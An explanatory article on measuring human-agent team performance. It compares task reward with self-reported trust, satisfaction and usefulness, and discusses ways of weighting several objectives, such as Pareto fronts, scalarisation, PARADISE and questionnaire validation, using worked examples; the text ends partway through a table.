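# Measuring human-agent team performance with task reward and self-reported trust, satisfaction and usefulness

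## What is measured when a team includes people

A human-agent team is a group of people and artificial agents (software or robots that act with some independence) working toward a common goal. Researchers usually measure how well such a team does with task measures, such as score, time or errors, and self-reports, in which the people rate the agent, the team or themselves. Many experiments now collect both. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), for example, reports team scores from a study in which 119 people each played with three agents, along with their ratings of workload, trust, coordination, satisfaction and fluency (how smoothly the actions of person and agent fit together).

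Task reward and self-reported preference can rank agents differently. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own, give each other a limited number of hints, and share a score of up to 25. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021), people played three games with each of two agents. Other-Play had learned the game by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), while SmartBot followed rules written by a programmer. One experienced participant scored 24 in a game with Other-Play and totalled 70 points over the three games with it, compared with 35 with SmartBot. Asked which agent they preferred, this participant chose SmartBot, at the most extreme point on the scale. The two other people who scored 24 with Other-Play gave the same answer.

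Which team was better depends on what the team was for. If the only goal was to score points, the pairing with Other-Play was twice as good. But the score doesn't measure whether a person would choose the same partner again, which matters if the team was also meant to provide such a partner. These three players stand out because of their high scores, so they show that the measures can conflict, but not how often they do. Across all 29 participants, the two agents' scores did not differ significantly.

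### Reward, and what it leaves out

In reinforcement learning an agent receives a number, the reward, at each step, and it learns to act so that the total is large. That total is the cumulative reward, or return:

G = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a team earns rewards of 1, 0 and 5 over three steps. With γ = 1 its return is 6, and with γ = 0.9 it is 1 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 5) = 5.05. A rival team that earns 3, 1 and 1 has lower returns in both cases, 5 and 4.71. But with γ = 0.5 the rival does better, with 3.75 against 2.25. So even a pure task measure depends on a judgement about how much speed matters. In Hanabi every correctly played card adds a point, so with γ = 1 the return is the final score.

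A team made up only of artificial agents can be evaluated by its return alone, because the designer defines what the team should achieve and there is no one else whose opinion needs measuring. The return does depend on who plays with whom. Hanabi researchers score an agent both with a copy of itself (self-play) and with agents it never met in training (cross-play). In the published results that Siu and colleagues collected, one learned agent averaged 24.0 in self-play and 3.0 in cross-play. Both figures are still returns in the same unit, and a designer who has written the reward badly can fix the problem by writing a better one.

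People have aims that the task reward doesn't include. A Hanabi player may want a partner who acts on hints. One participant complained about the Other-Play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Another player may want to learn the game or stay in charge.

A person can also refuse to use an agent. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of why people use automation badly, mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the potential benefit. A controller that nobody switches on contributes nothing to the task reward, however high its return in testing. The reward may also leave out the person's effort. Lee and See point out that operators may leave automation off because engaging it takes more effort than it is worth. A designer could subtract a penalty for effort from the reward, and weighted sums of this kind are common,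 but someone still has to measure the effort, usually by asking the person.

### What the questions ask about

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does with the agent, such as accepting its advice or not intervening. The two often go together, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that a person may have to rely on a system they distrust. A questionnaire can measure only intended reliance, so measuring actual reliance requires a record of what the person did.

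Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an agent and how capable the agent is. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds capability and distrust when trust falls short of it. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. No single questionnaire item measures calibration, because calibration compares a rating with a fact about the agent, and the two are in different units. For example, it is hard to say whether 5 out of 7 is the right amount of trust in a system that is correct 75% of the time.

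People who give a system the same trust rating may rely on it differently, and one way to detect this is to look at reliance case by case. Suppose a system gives 24 pieces of advice, of which 18 are right. A person who accepts all 24 has over-relied on it six times. A person who accepts only the 18 has relied on it appropriately, and one who rejects some of the 18 has under-relied on it.

The remaining concepts are easier to define. Satisfaction is how content a person is with the agent or with the experience of working with it. Perceived usefulness comes from work on why employees adopt or ignore office software. *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) introduced a scale for it, and *Technology Acceptance Model*, a short reference entry on that work, defines it as how far a person believes that a system would improve their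 job performance. The belief need not be true. Perceived performance is a person's rating of how well they, the agent or the team did. Workload is the demand that the task placed on the person. The usual instrument is the Task Load Index, a weighted average of six ratings, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s.

| Concept | Sample item | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | "I can trust the AI assistant" | An attitude |
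| Intended reliance | "I would follow the system's recommendation" | A forecast of one's own behaviour |
| Satisfaction | "Overall, I am satisfied with how easy it was to use this system" | A feeling |
| Perceived usefulness | The product "would enable me to accomplish tasks more quickly" | A forecast about results |
| Perceived performance | "The team is playing well" | A judgement of fact |
| Workload | "How hard did you have to work…?" | An account of effort |

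The trust and reliance items come from McGrath and colleagues, whose study appears below. The performance item comes from Siu and colleagues, and the usefulness item comes from Davis's scale, as reproduced in MeasuringU's *Measuring Usefulness*.

Whether an answer can be wrong depends on its entry in the right-hand column. Anyone can check the claim "The team is playing well" against the score, and a forecast about usefulness can later turn out false. A score cannot refute a feeling of satisfaction. Trust is an intermediate case because it can be unwarranted, but finding that out takes evidence about the agent as well as the person.

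Real items are less clear-cut than the table suggests. The performance item in the Task Load Index asks for a single rating of how successful people think they were and how satisfied they were, so someone who succeeded but was dissatisfied has no correct answer. A low workload rating can also be misread as a good result. Siu and colleagues gathered from participants' comments that low workload with Other-Play often meant that the person had become frustrated and given up on cooperating.

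### From answers to numbers

Most of these questions are Likert items, which are statements that people rate on a graded scale, often from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Researchers reverse the scores on negative items, so that a 2 on "I do not trust the agent" becomes a 6, and then average several items on the same concept into one score. For convenience, this averaging treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, but people may not use the scale that way.

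Researchers usually compare two sets of numbers using the correlation coefficient, r. It ranges from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together along a straight line; 0 means no such relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear relation with the other accounts for. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), the score that people and agents reached together correlated at about 0.35 with people's ratings of the agents' teamwork, so the score accounted for about 12% of the variation in the ratings.

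Reliability is consistency: whether a scale would give about the same number again, and whether its items agree with one another. The usual statistic for agreement among items is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for k items whose average correlation with one another is r̄, it is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄).

Cronbach's alpha rises with both the number of items in a scale and the correlation between them. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath et al., 2025) reports an alpha of 0.94 for a widely used 12-item trust scale and 0.97 for a three-item version of it. Twelve items reach 0.94 with an average correlation of only about 0.57, but three items need about 0.92 to reach 0.97, so the short version comes close to asking the same question three times.

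A consistent scale can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after, and researchers assess it using several kinds of evidence. McGrath and colleagues had 270 people read short descriptions of an AI system that performed well or badly. Trust scores were higher for the good performer in all three applications they tried, as expected if the scale measures trust. But despite the high alpha, the 12 items split into two clusters, one about trust and one about distrust, though the researchers acknowledge that the negative wording of some items may explain the split. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025) likewise found two factors in a trust questionnaire designed to have one, and argues that trust and distrust are distinct concepts. If so, averaging all the items gives the same score to a person who marks every midpoint and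 a person who has strong trust and strong distrust at once.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) noted that researchers had yet to determine the reliability and validity of a growing number of alternative trust measures. Even the Task Load Index meets only five of the 13 quality checks in the HRI Scale Database's entry *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), partly because the original publication gave no reliability figure.

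### Three uses of a self-report

Researchers use the same rating as an outcome that matters for its own sake, as a stand-in for task performance, or as a predictor of whether people will use the agent later. They don't always say which use they intend, and evidence that would justify one use does little to justify the others.

A rating can be treated as an outcome in itself. *Assessing Performance in Human-AI Teams* (Schelble, 2025) counts satisfaction with the team and with the AI teammate as part of team effectiveness, alongside accuracy and efficiency. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) similarly uses ratings of fluency, trust, satisfaction and work balance to check that an agent with higher scores is not also a much worse partner to play with. Ratings used this way need reliability and construct validity, but they don't need to agree with the score, since a satisfaction rating that tracked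 the score perfectly would add no information.

Ratings can replace a task measure that is expensive or hard to define only if they rank the agents in the same order as that measure would. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports a case where they did not. Participants looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and explained it either by listing the main ingredients it had recognised or by showing four other plates it had classed as similar. People trusted and preferred the ingredient lists but were better at catching the AI's mistakes when they saw the example plates, so an evaluator with only the ratings would have picked the explanation that was worse for catching mistakes.

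In a companion experiment with the same photographs, participants guessed what the AI would decide, and they trusted and preferred the example plates. So ratings from one task did not predict ratings from the other, let alone performance.

Ratings and scores can correlate positively across participants even if everyone rates the worse agent higher, because skilled players may score well and rate generously whichever agent they get. A positive correlation therefore doesn't show that one measure can stand in for the other.

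Davis aimed at prediction from the start, proposing "user acceptance testing" in a doctoral thesis (1985) so that designers could evaluate a system before putting it into service. The resulting theory holds that perceived usefulness and ease of use shape a person's intention to use a technology, and that intention predicts use (Marikyan and Papagiannidis, 2023, *Technology Acceptance Model*). *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1989) found a correlation of 0.63 between intention and usage at the end of a 14-week period, which means intention explained about 40% of the variation in usage. Perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variation in intentions.

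That is respectable support, but showing that a rating predicts behavior requires evidence of what people later do. When intention and usage both come from the same person's questionnaire, a wish to appear consistent can inflate the link between them. For this reason *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, a later test with an email system, recorded actual usage instead of self-reported usage. Studies of trust in AI often measure intention but not usage. In McGrath and colleagues' first two experiments, statistical models that included trust scores explained over 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use a system. But the participants had only read about the system, and McGrath and colleagues warn that people do not always act as they intend. The Hanabi experiment also ended with a questionnaire, so it is unknown which agent the player with 70 points would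 have picked for a seventh game, or whether a prize for the score would have changed that choice.

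## Formal ways to combine several objectives and ratings

A designer choosing one agent needs a way to weigh each agent's score against its ratings. In an invented example, three agents play a cooperative card game with people, who then rate their trust in the agent from 1 to 7.

| Agent | Average return | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3 |
| B | 16 | 3.2 |
| C | 12 | 6 |

People score well with A but don't trust it much, and the reverse is true of C. The choice between them depends on how many points of return a point of trust is worth. The methods below differ mainly in how they set that number or avoid setting it.

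### Vector-valued reward and the Pareto front

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a vector of rewards at each step, one for each objective, instead of a single reward. The return is also a vector, containing the discounted sum of rewards for each objective.

A trust rating doesn't fit this scheme well because people usually give it once, at the end. Researchers can treat it as a reward at the last step or report it separately alongside the return, as in the table.

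Vectors, unlike single numbers, can't always be ranked. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of agents that no other agent dominates. A, B and C all dominate an agent D that plays random cards and has a return of 1 and a trust rating of 1. None of those three dominates another, so they form the front. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that choosing among agents on the front requires information about which objectives matter more.

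Even dominance assumes that a higher score is better on every measure. This assumption is safe for the return but not for trust. If people overtrust C and stop checking for mistakes, a trust rating of 6 may be worse than a 5.

### Weighted sums

Scalarisation turns the vector into one number. The linear form multiplies each measure by a positive weight and adds the results. With two measures only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so the score can be written as return + λ × trust, where λ (lambda) is the number of points of return that one point of trust is worth:

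- A scores 20 + 3λ
- B scores 16 + 3.2λ
- C scores 12 + 6λ

B scores higher than A only if λ is above 20, and higher than C only if λ is below about 1.43. No value satisfies both conditions, so no positive weights select B, even though nothing dominates it. A scores highest when λ is below 2.67, and C when it is above. On a graph of trust against return, B lies below the straight line from A to C, and maximizing a weighted sum never selects a point below such a line.

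Researchers differ on how serious this problem is. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) lists it as a limitation of linear weights, along with the inability to give one objective strict priority, but still uses them because they are simple and easy to interpret. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cite a proof that linear weights can recover every point on the front.

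The two positions are compatible because the proof covers agents that may choose at random. Suppose a coin toss before each game decides whether A or C plays. The average return is 16 and, if trust averages the same way, the average trust is 4.5. This mixture dominates B, so B is no longer on the front and the weighted sum does not need to find it.

But trust may not average in the same way, because someone who plays with A in one game and C in the next could end up trusting neither. An evaluator comparing three finished agents also may not be free to deploy a mixture. The dip can therefore be a problem for teams that include people.

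Other formulas, such as Chebyshev scalarisation, can select B. Chebyshev scalarisation measures how far each option falls short of an ideal point, which in the card game combines the best return with the best trust, (20, 6). Each shortfall is multiplied by its weight, the larger of the two results is the agent's score, and the lowest score wins. This example ignores that the full method moves the ideal point slightly further out. With a weight of ⅓ on return and ⅔ on trust, A scores 2.00, B 1.87 and C 2.67, so B wins. Chebyshev scalarisation still needs weights, though, and Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, found that both it and linear weighting favoured certain regions of the front and often failed to retain good solutions found during training.

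If a formula isn't a plain weighted sum, evaluators also have to decide whether to apply it to the average or to each outcome, because the results can differ. Suppose a game counts as a success at 15 points or more. An agent that always scores 16 always succeeds, while one that alternates between 24 and 8 has the same average but succeeds half the time. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days can make up for late ones, but if every late arrival brings a fine, each journey has to be judged separately. Ratings have the same problem, since an average trust of 4 could mean that everyone chose 4 or that half chose 1 and half chose 7.

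### Standardised scores and the irrelevant agent

Adding raw numbers makes one point of trust worth exactly one point of return, which is an accident of the units. A common remedy is to convert each measure to z-scores:

N(x) = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the values are spread, and a z-score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average. Adding the two z-scores seems to give return and trust equal weight. The results below use the population standard deviation, first for the original three agents and then with the random agent D included.

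| Agent | Sum without D | Sum with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| B | −0.63 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.19 | 1.48 |
| D | – | −2.88 |

Without D, A wins. With D, C wins, although nothing about A or C has changed and nobody would consider choosing D.

This happens because adding z-scores sets the exchange rate between return and trust to the ratio of their standard deviations. For the original agents this is 3.27 / 1.37, or about 2.4 points of return per point of trust, which is below the 2.67 at which A and C tie. Adding D, whose return is very low, more than doubles the standard deviation of the returns but raises that of the trust ratings by only 30%, so the rate rises to about 4.0 and C wins. Evaluators often include a random agent as a baseline, and could cause such a reversal without noticing.

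With fixed ranges, the winner doesn't depend on whether D is included, but the choice of ranges also sets the relative weights of return and trust. If the return can run from 0 to 25 and trust from 1 to 7, rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 makes a point of trust worth 25/6, or 4.2, points of return, and C wins. If an evaluator considers 10 the lowest acceptable return and rescales from 10 to 25 instead, a point of trust is worth 2.5 points of return, and A wins.

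### PARADISE: learning the weights from satisfaction

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed getting the weights from users. It is a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue agents, such as a telephone service for train times. Earlier researchers had compared a cautious agent, which asked callers to confirm what it had heard, with a quick one, which put its guess into the next question and left callers to object. The cautious agent completed more requests, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the researchers had no way to tell which difference mattered more.

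PARADISE begins with task success. The evaluator lists the facts that caller and agent must exchange, such as the departure city and the time of the train, and checks how many were correct at the end of the call. The measure is the kappa coefficient, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of facts that were correct, and P(E) is the proportion expected by chance. In the paper's invented data, P(E) is 0.079. The cautious agent's P(A) of 0.795 gives a κ of 0.777, and the quick agent's P(A) of 0.59 gives a κ of 0.555.

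The evaluator then counts the costs of each conversation, c₁, c₂ and so on. These might include the total number of utterances and the number of repairs, which are utterances spent on correcting a misunderstanding. Success and costs are in different units, so each is standardised before they are combined:

Performance = α N(κ) − Σᵢ wᵢ N(cᵢ)

Here α is simply the weight on success and has nothing to do with Cronbach's alpha. To find α and the weights wᵢ, the evaluator asks callers how satisfied they were and runs a linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict their answers from κ and the costs. Walker and colleagues did this for 16 invented callers. The total number of utterances dropped out, partly because it was almost redundant with repairs (the two correlated at 0.91). What remained was

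Performance = 0.40 N(κ) − 0.78 N(repairs),

which accounted for 92% of the variation in satisfaction. The cautious agent is about 0.24 standard deviations above average on success and 0.69 above average on repairs, so its performance is 0.10 − 0.54 = −0.44. The quick agent gets +0.44, though with so few callers the difference was not statistically significant. In the original units, the formula makes the step from complete failure to complete success worth about 18 repairs.

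PARADISE predicts satisfaction, which it treats as the ultimate criterion because researchers often use it as a sign of how usable a system is. Success counts only to the extent that it makes callers satisfied. Once evaluators know the weights, they can estimate satisfaction without asking callers.

The premise fails when callers don't know how well they did. Suppose four callers each have a different combination of right or wrong train and few or many repairs, and they rate their satisfaction as follows:

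| | Few repairs | Many repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right train | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong train, and the caller knows | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong train, but the caller doesn't know | 6 | 4 |

If callers who were given the wrong train know it is wrong, the regression gives success a weight of 1.5 and repairs a weight of 1. If they don't know, the weight on success is 0 and the weight on repairs is still 1, so a quick agent that always gives the wrong train would score higher than a slow one that is always right. The formula fits the ratings perfectly in both cases, so a good fit does not rule out this problem. If half of the misinformed callers find out, the weight on success is 0.75, still less than the weight on repairs.

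Walker, Litman and colleagues (1998) found a similar problem in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, which applied the method to two working systems, one that read out email over the telephone and one that gave train schedules. After each task, users said whether they thought they had completed it. In both systems this belief predicted satisfaction and entered the formula, while κ did not, because users were sometimes wrong about whether they had completed the task. Asking for the rating after the traveller has reached the station would reduce the problem.

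Walker and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from no answer, although a traveller might much prefer no answer. They show how an agent could use the formula as its reward and learn which style of conversation scores best. An error in the weights would then affect the agent's behaviour as well as its evaluation. The same risk applies to robots whose reward includes a term for trust.

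The weights can also be unstable. In *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006) ran two experiments with a weather information service, with 76 and 68 users. In both, a person secretly interpreted the users' speech. For each experiment, they fitted a formula to the ratings they thought reflected how well the system managed the conversation. The two formulas had no predictor in common. This may be partly because a person also managed the conversation in the first experiment, while software did so in the second. But they also warn that small variations in the data can change the weights a lot when predictors are highly correlated.

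Success was nearly universal in these experiments, with average κ values of 0.94 and 0.98. A regression can't show much about the importance of success when almost everyone succeeded, so a low weight may only mean that a measure hardly varied.

Success and costs may also leave out much of what makes people satisfied. *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* (Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, 2011) applied the method to conversations between librarians and library users and found that those measures didn't predict satisfaction well. One measure that helped somewhat was how often the two people talked over each other while chatting about something other than the task, presumably a sign of rapport.

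If the method were applied to the card game with trust instead of satisfaction as the ultimate criterion, it would rate agents lower for scoring more points. Return and trust have a correlation of −0.89 across A, B and C, so a regression of trust on return would give return a negative weight.

### The Single Usability Metric

Other composites include satisfaction as one of several components. *A Method to Standardize Usability Metrics Into a Single Score* (Sauro and Kindlund, 2005) combines task completion, errors, time and satisfaction into a Single Usability Metric. The data came from 1,860 observed task attempts by 129 people using financial and accounting software.

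Sauro and Kindlund chose the weights with principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation in a set of measures as possible. The best sum captured 56% of the variation. Its weights on the four measures were nearly equal in size, between 0.46 and 0.52, with errors and time counting against usability. Sauro and Kindlund therefore took a simple average of the four standardised measures.

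Sauro and Kindlund standardise mostly against fixed targets. For satisfaction on a five-point scale, the target is 4, which earlier research had found typical of systems with good usability. The evaluator subtracts that target from a product's average rating and divides by the standard deviation of its users' ratings. A standard normal table converts a completion rate of 80% to a z-score of about 0.84. Because each product is compared with a target, adding a bad product to the study doesn't change the scores of the others, and the reversal caused by agent D can't occur. For a related reason, Sauro and Kindlund don't use the components directly, since component scores depend on the sample and can't be compared across studies.

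The equal weights are harder to justify. They reflect that the four measures overlapped with the shared component to about the same degree, not that the measures matter equally. An error in payroll software could be far more serious than a slow task. An average can hide errors. Sauro and Kindlund saw people finish a task quickly, successfully and with high satisfaction while making undesirable errors that only the error count revealed.

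The method also depends on the measures broadly agreeing. In the pooled data, satisfaction correlated at 0.45 with completion and −0.48 with time, so the component could plausibly represent usability. In the card game, return and trust move in opposite directions, so the first component would be the difference between them. It would capture 95% of the variation but would not show which agent is better. This method therefore works best when the measures agree, but the choice of weights matters least in that case.

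### Whether ratings can be added at all

The steps on an ordinal rating scale needn't be equal, so an average can mislead. Suppose two people both give one agent a 4, while another agent gets a 2 and a 7. The second agent has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. But if the steps above 4 are half as large as those below, the 7 should count as 5.5, which lowers the second agent's average to 3.75 and ranks the first agent higher. Sauro and Kindlund describe satisfaction as ordinal in one passage and treat its average as continuous in another. Averaging ordinal ratings is common and often harmless, but it may change the ranking when agents' averages are close.

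The PARADISE survey asks, among other things, whether the system was easy to understand, whether it was slow to reply and whether the person would use it regularly. According to Hajdinjak and Mihelič, Kate Hone and Robert Graham argue that adding the answers makes sense only if all the items measure the same thing. Hajdinjak and Mihelič suggest adding only the items about the part of the system under study.

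Adding ratings and task measures in a weighted sum also assumes that the value of a point on one measure doesn't depend on the others. Walker and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, and note that future data might require extra terms for interactions between measures. Trust probably needs such a term. A weighted sum adds the same amount for an extra point of trust in a capable agent, which may lead people to use it more, as for an extra point in an incapable one, which may lead them to accept more mistakes.

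Researchers can also ask people to compare whole outcomes. In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual model for learning a reward from such comparisons, each outcome has a single value, and the larger the difference between two values, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-valued outcome. If the objectives conflict, people may be unable to choose, and researchers commonly discard those answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, keep them by using a model that allows four answers: the first outcome is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable.

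The model gives each outcome a value on every objective and bases the probability of "incomparable" on how unevenly the differences are spread. Suppose one outcome is 3 units better on one objective and 3 units worse on the other. The differences add up to zero, so the usual model predicts an even split between the two outcomes, as it would if they were identical. With one plausible choice of settings, the new model gives "incomparable" a probability of 94% for this pair. For two identical outcomes, its most likely answer is "equal", at 48%. The new model is harder to fit, however. Drago and colleagues prove that any model meeting their basic requirements loses convexity, a mathematical property that normally helps a learning algorithm find the best fit. The designer must also know how many objectives there are.

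### Whose weights count

An engineer who combines several objectives into a single reward has already chosen their weights. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineer shouldn't make this decision. In managing a reservoir, for example, the government and the people affected should decide how to balance irrigation against flood risk. The engineer would also be guessing at the results, because doubling the reward for electricity doesn't necessarily double the electricity produced. Hayes and colleagues recommend first finding a set of good options, then letting the people responsible choose one.

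PARADISE lets whoever fills in the questionnaire determine the weights. That may be reasonable for a train timetable system, but in a hospital the team's results also affect patients, who may not be the ones rating the software. Averaging over users can also produce weights that few of them hold. Suppose three card players value a point of trust at 1, 1 and 7 points of return. The average is 3, and C scores highest at that weight, but two of the three players would choose A.

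The right weights may also depend on the kind of work. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) suggests prioritizing fluency when a person and an AI write code together in real time. When the AI recommends and the person decides, it suggests putting more emphasis on calibration and on how well people override the AI. It doesn't specify numerical weights or who should set them.

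### Reporting more than one number

The simplest alternative to a composite score is to report each measure separately. Kulveit and colleagues argue that evaluations should test people and AI working together, and propose a scorecard with three groups of measures.

| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Team task performance | Quality of results, time and resources, stability across conditions, novelty |
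| Human-centric outcomes | User experience, learning, mental effort, appropriate reliance, sense of control |
| Collaborative fluency | Communication overhead, common ground, responsiveness, recovery from mistakes |

As a first test, they suggest giving software developers real problems from open-source projects. Some developers would work alone, some would work with an AI live, and some would hand work back and forth with it. In a fourth condition, the AI would work alone. Evaluators would record the problems solved, the time taken and how often people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. They would also test how well people solve new problems unaided before and after the session. Most of these measures record task performance or behaviour, so the plan avoids some of the difficulties with ratings.

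A scorecard shows the trade-offs between agents but rarely determines which agent is better overall. If the 13 measures in the table were independent and never tied, one of two agents would dominate the other, meaning it was better on every measure, in only 1 of every 4,096 pairs. Real measures are correlated, so dominance would be more common, but most choices would still require a judgement. A long list also makes it easy to emphasise whichever measures favour a preferred agent, unless the evaluator names the important ones in advance.

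Another option is to set a floor on one measure and maximise the other. If trust must be at least 4, C is the only candidate. If the return must be at least 15, A and B qualify, and B is chosen because it has higher trust. This method requires no exchange rate between the measures and can select agents that a weighted sum misses. It also suits cases in which a shortfall on one measure can't be offset by another, as with safety. But the result can change abruptly at the threshold, and here choosing B over A gives up four points of return for 0.2 points of trust, a difference that could easily be noise. Hayes and colleagues describe a related method that ranks the objectives by priority and permits a limited loss on the first to gain on the second.

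Evaluators can also show how the top-ranked option changes over a range of weights, which can reveal options that a single formula would miss. Hayes and colleagues describe two studies of a machine clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. The first study used one fixed reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining the two aims and found some better solutions.

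However, counting how many weights each agent wins is misleading, because the count depends on how the measures are scaled. If the weight on return goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with the rest on trust, A wins at 8 of the 11 settings. If both measures are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, using their full ranges of 0 to 25 for return and 1 to 7 for trust, C wins at 7 of the 11. Reporting the exchange rate at which the winner changes is clearer. A is better if a point of trust is worth less than 2.67 points of return, and C is better above that rate. The rate is also uncertain. If C's average trust were 5.5 instead of 6, it would be 3.2.

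## Questionnaire studies: what trust and teamwork scales capture

A trust rating depends on which statements people responded to, in what order, and how they understood them. A weighted sum does not account for this, because it treats a rating of 6 as a fixed quantity, like a task return of 12. Researchers can check for many of these effects before they use a scale in an experiment.

### How researchers build and check a scale

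To build a trust or teamwork scale, researchers start from a definition of the concept and write candidate statements, usually more than they expect to keep. A sample of people rates the statements, and the researchers drop any that correlate poorly with the rest or that almost everyone answers the same way.

Factor analysis then estimates how many separate things the remaining items measure. It assumes that the answers correlate because they depend on a few underlying quantities, called factors. With a single factor, an item's loading is its correlation with that factor, and the correlation between two items should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. The analysis estimates the loadings from the observed correlations. If trust items correlate with one another and workload items do too, but the two sets barely correlate, two factors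 are needed to reproduce the pattern. In an exploratory analysis, researchers use the data to choose the number of factors, while in a confirmatory analysis they test a structure they chose beforehand.

The next step is to check internal consistency, usually with Cronbach's alpha, and then to compare the scale with others. A scale has convergent validity if it correlates with measures of related concepts, and discriminant validity if it correlates less with measures of different ones. Both tests depend on predictions made in advance. McGrath and colleagues expected trust in an AI system to correlate with a general tendency to trust machines and with a general tendency to trust people. The first prediction mostly held. The second failed for all three applications in their first experiment and for two of three in their second. That failure suggests the scale doesn't just measure how trusting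 people are, but it shouldn't be counted as discriminant validity because they had predicted the opposite.

### The Perceived Cooperativity and Teaming Perception Scales

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, went through most of these steps for two new scales.

The Perceived Cooperativity Scale comes from joint activity theory. In this theory, partners in a task need shared knowledge and must be able to predict and redirect each other. Earlier researchers had used the theory to list eight characteristics of a good artificial partner, such as making its intentions visible, knowing its own limits and responding to guidance. Attig and colleagues turned the list into 15 statements, such as "I had the feeling that the agent was dependable", which people rate from 1 to 6.

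The Teaming Perception Scale draws on evolutionary theory, which defines a cooperative act as one that leaves the actor worse off and benefits someone else, and on philosophical work about shared goals. It has three statements about the team ("The agent and I were a team"), three about the partner ("The agent supported me") and three about oneself ("I supported the agent"). It includes the statements about oneself because, according to this theory, people can't feel part of a team unless they contribute to it.

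The first scale is meant for a single stretch of work, and the second for a feeling that builds up over repeated work together. The three studies, with 409 participants in total, all used short interactions, so they provide little evidence about that feeling.

| Study | Participants | Partners they rated | Scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | 94 students | Another person, a rule-based agent and an agent trained by reinforcement learning | Both |
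| Language model | 182 people recruited online | Four versions of a fact-checking chatbot | Both |
| Decision support | 133 drivers of electric cars | Tesla's trip planner | Cooperativity only |

Of the four chatbots, one did only what the user wanted, a second also supplied sources, a third also simplified the text against the user's wishes, and a fourth didn't help with the factual errors at all. Attig and colleagues left the teaming scale out of the third study because a trip planner has too little agency to be a teammate.

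They dropped one cooperativity item, about whether the partner realised that the two had different approaches. Hanabi players were unsure how to answer it, and for two of the three partners it correlated with the rest of the scale at only about 0.3. A single factor fitted the other 14 items acceptably in most samples. It fitted badly for the chatbot that supplied sources, with a comparative fit index of 0.80 against a common minimum of 0.90, although alpha in that sample was still 0.90.

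The structure of the teaming scale was less clear. In the Hanabi data, most of the team and partner items grouped together in exploratory analysis, so players may not have separated "we were a team" from "my partner helped". Two items about putting aside one's own goals tended to form a separate group. Hanabi partners share the same goal, so players had no separate goals to put aside. Attig and colleagues kept the three groups of items from their theory, which fitted the chatbot data about as well or better.

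The table gives the average alpha for each scale or subscale and the range of its correlations with three other ratings across the samples. The studies measured usefulness only for the chatbots.

| | Alpha | Competence | Warmth | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperativity | 0.93 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.43 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Team | 0.91 | 0.53 to 0.77 | 0.45 to 0.68 | 0.39 to 0.66 |
| Partner | 0.77 | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.48 to 0.71 | 0.43 to 0.71 |
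| Self | 0.55 | −0.36 to 0.50 | −0.25 to 0.53 | 0.25 to 0.27 |

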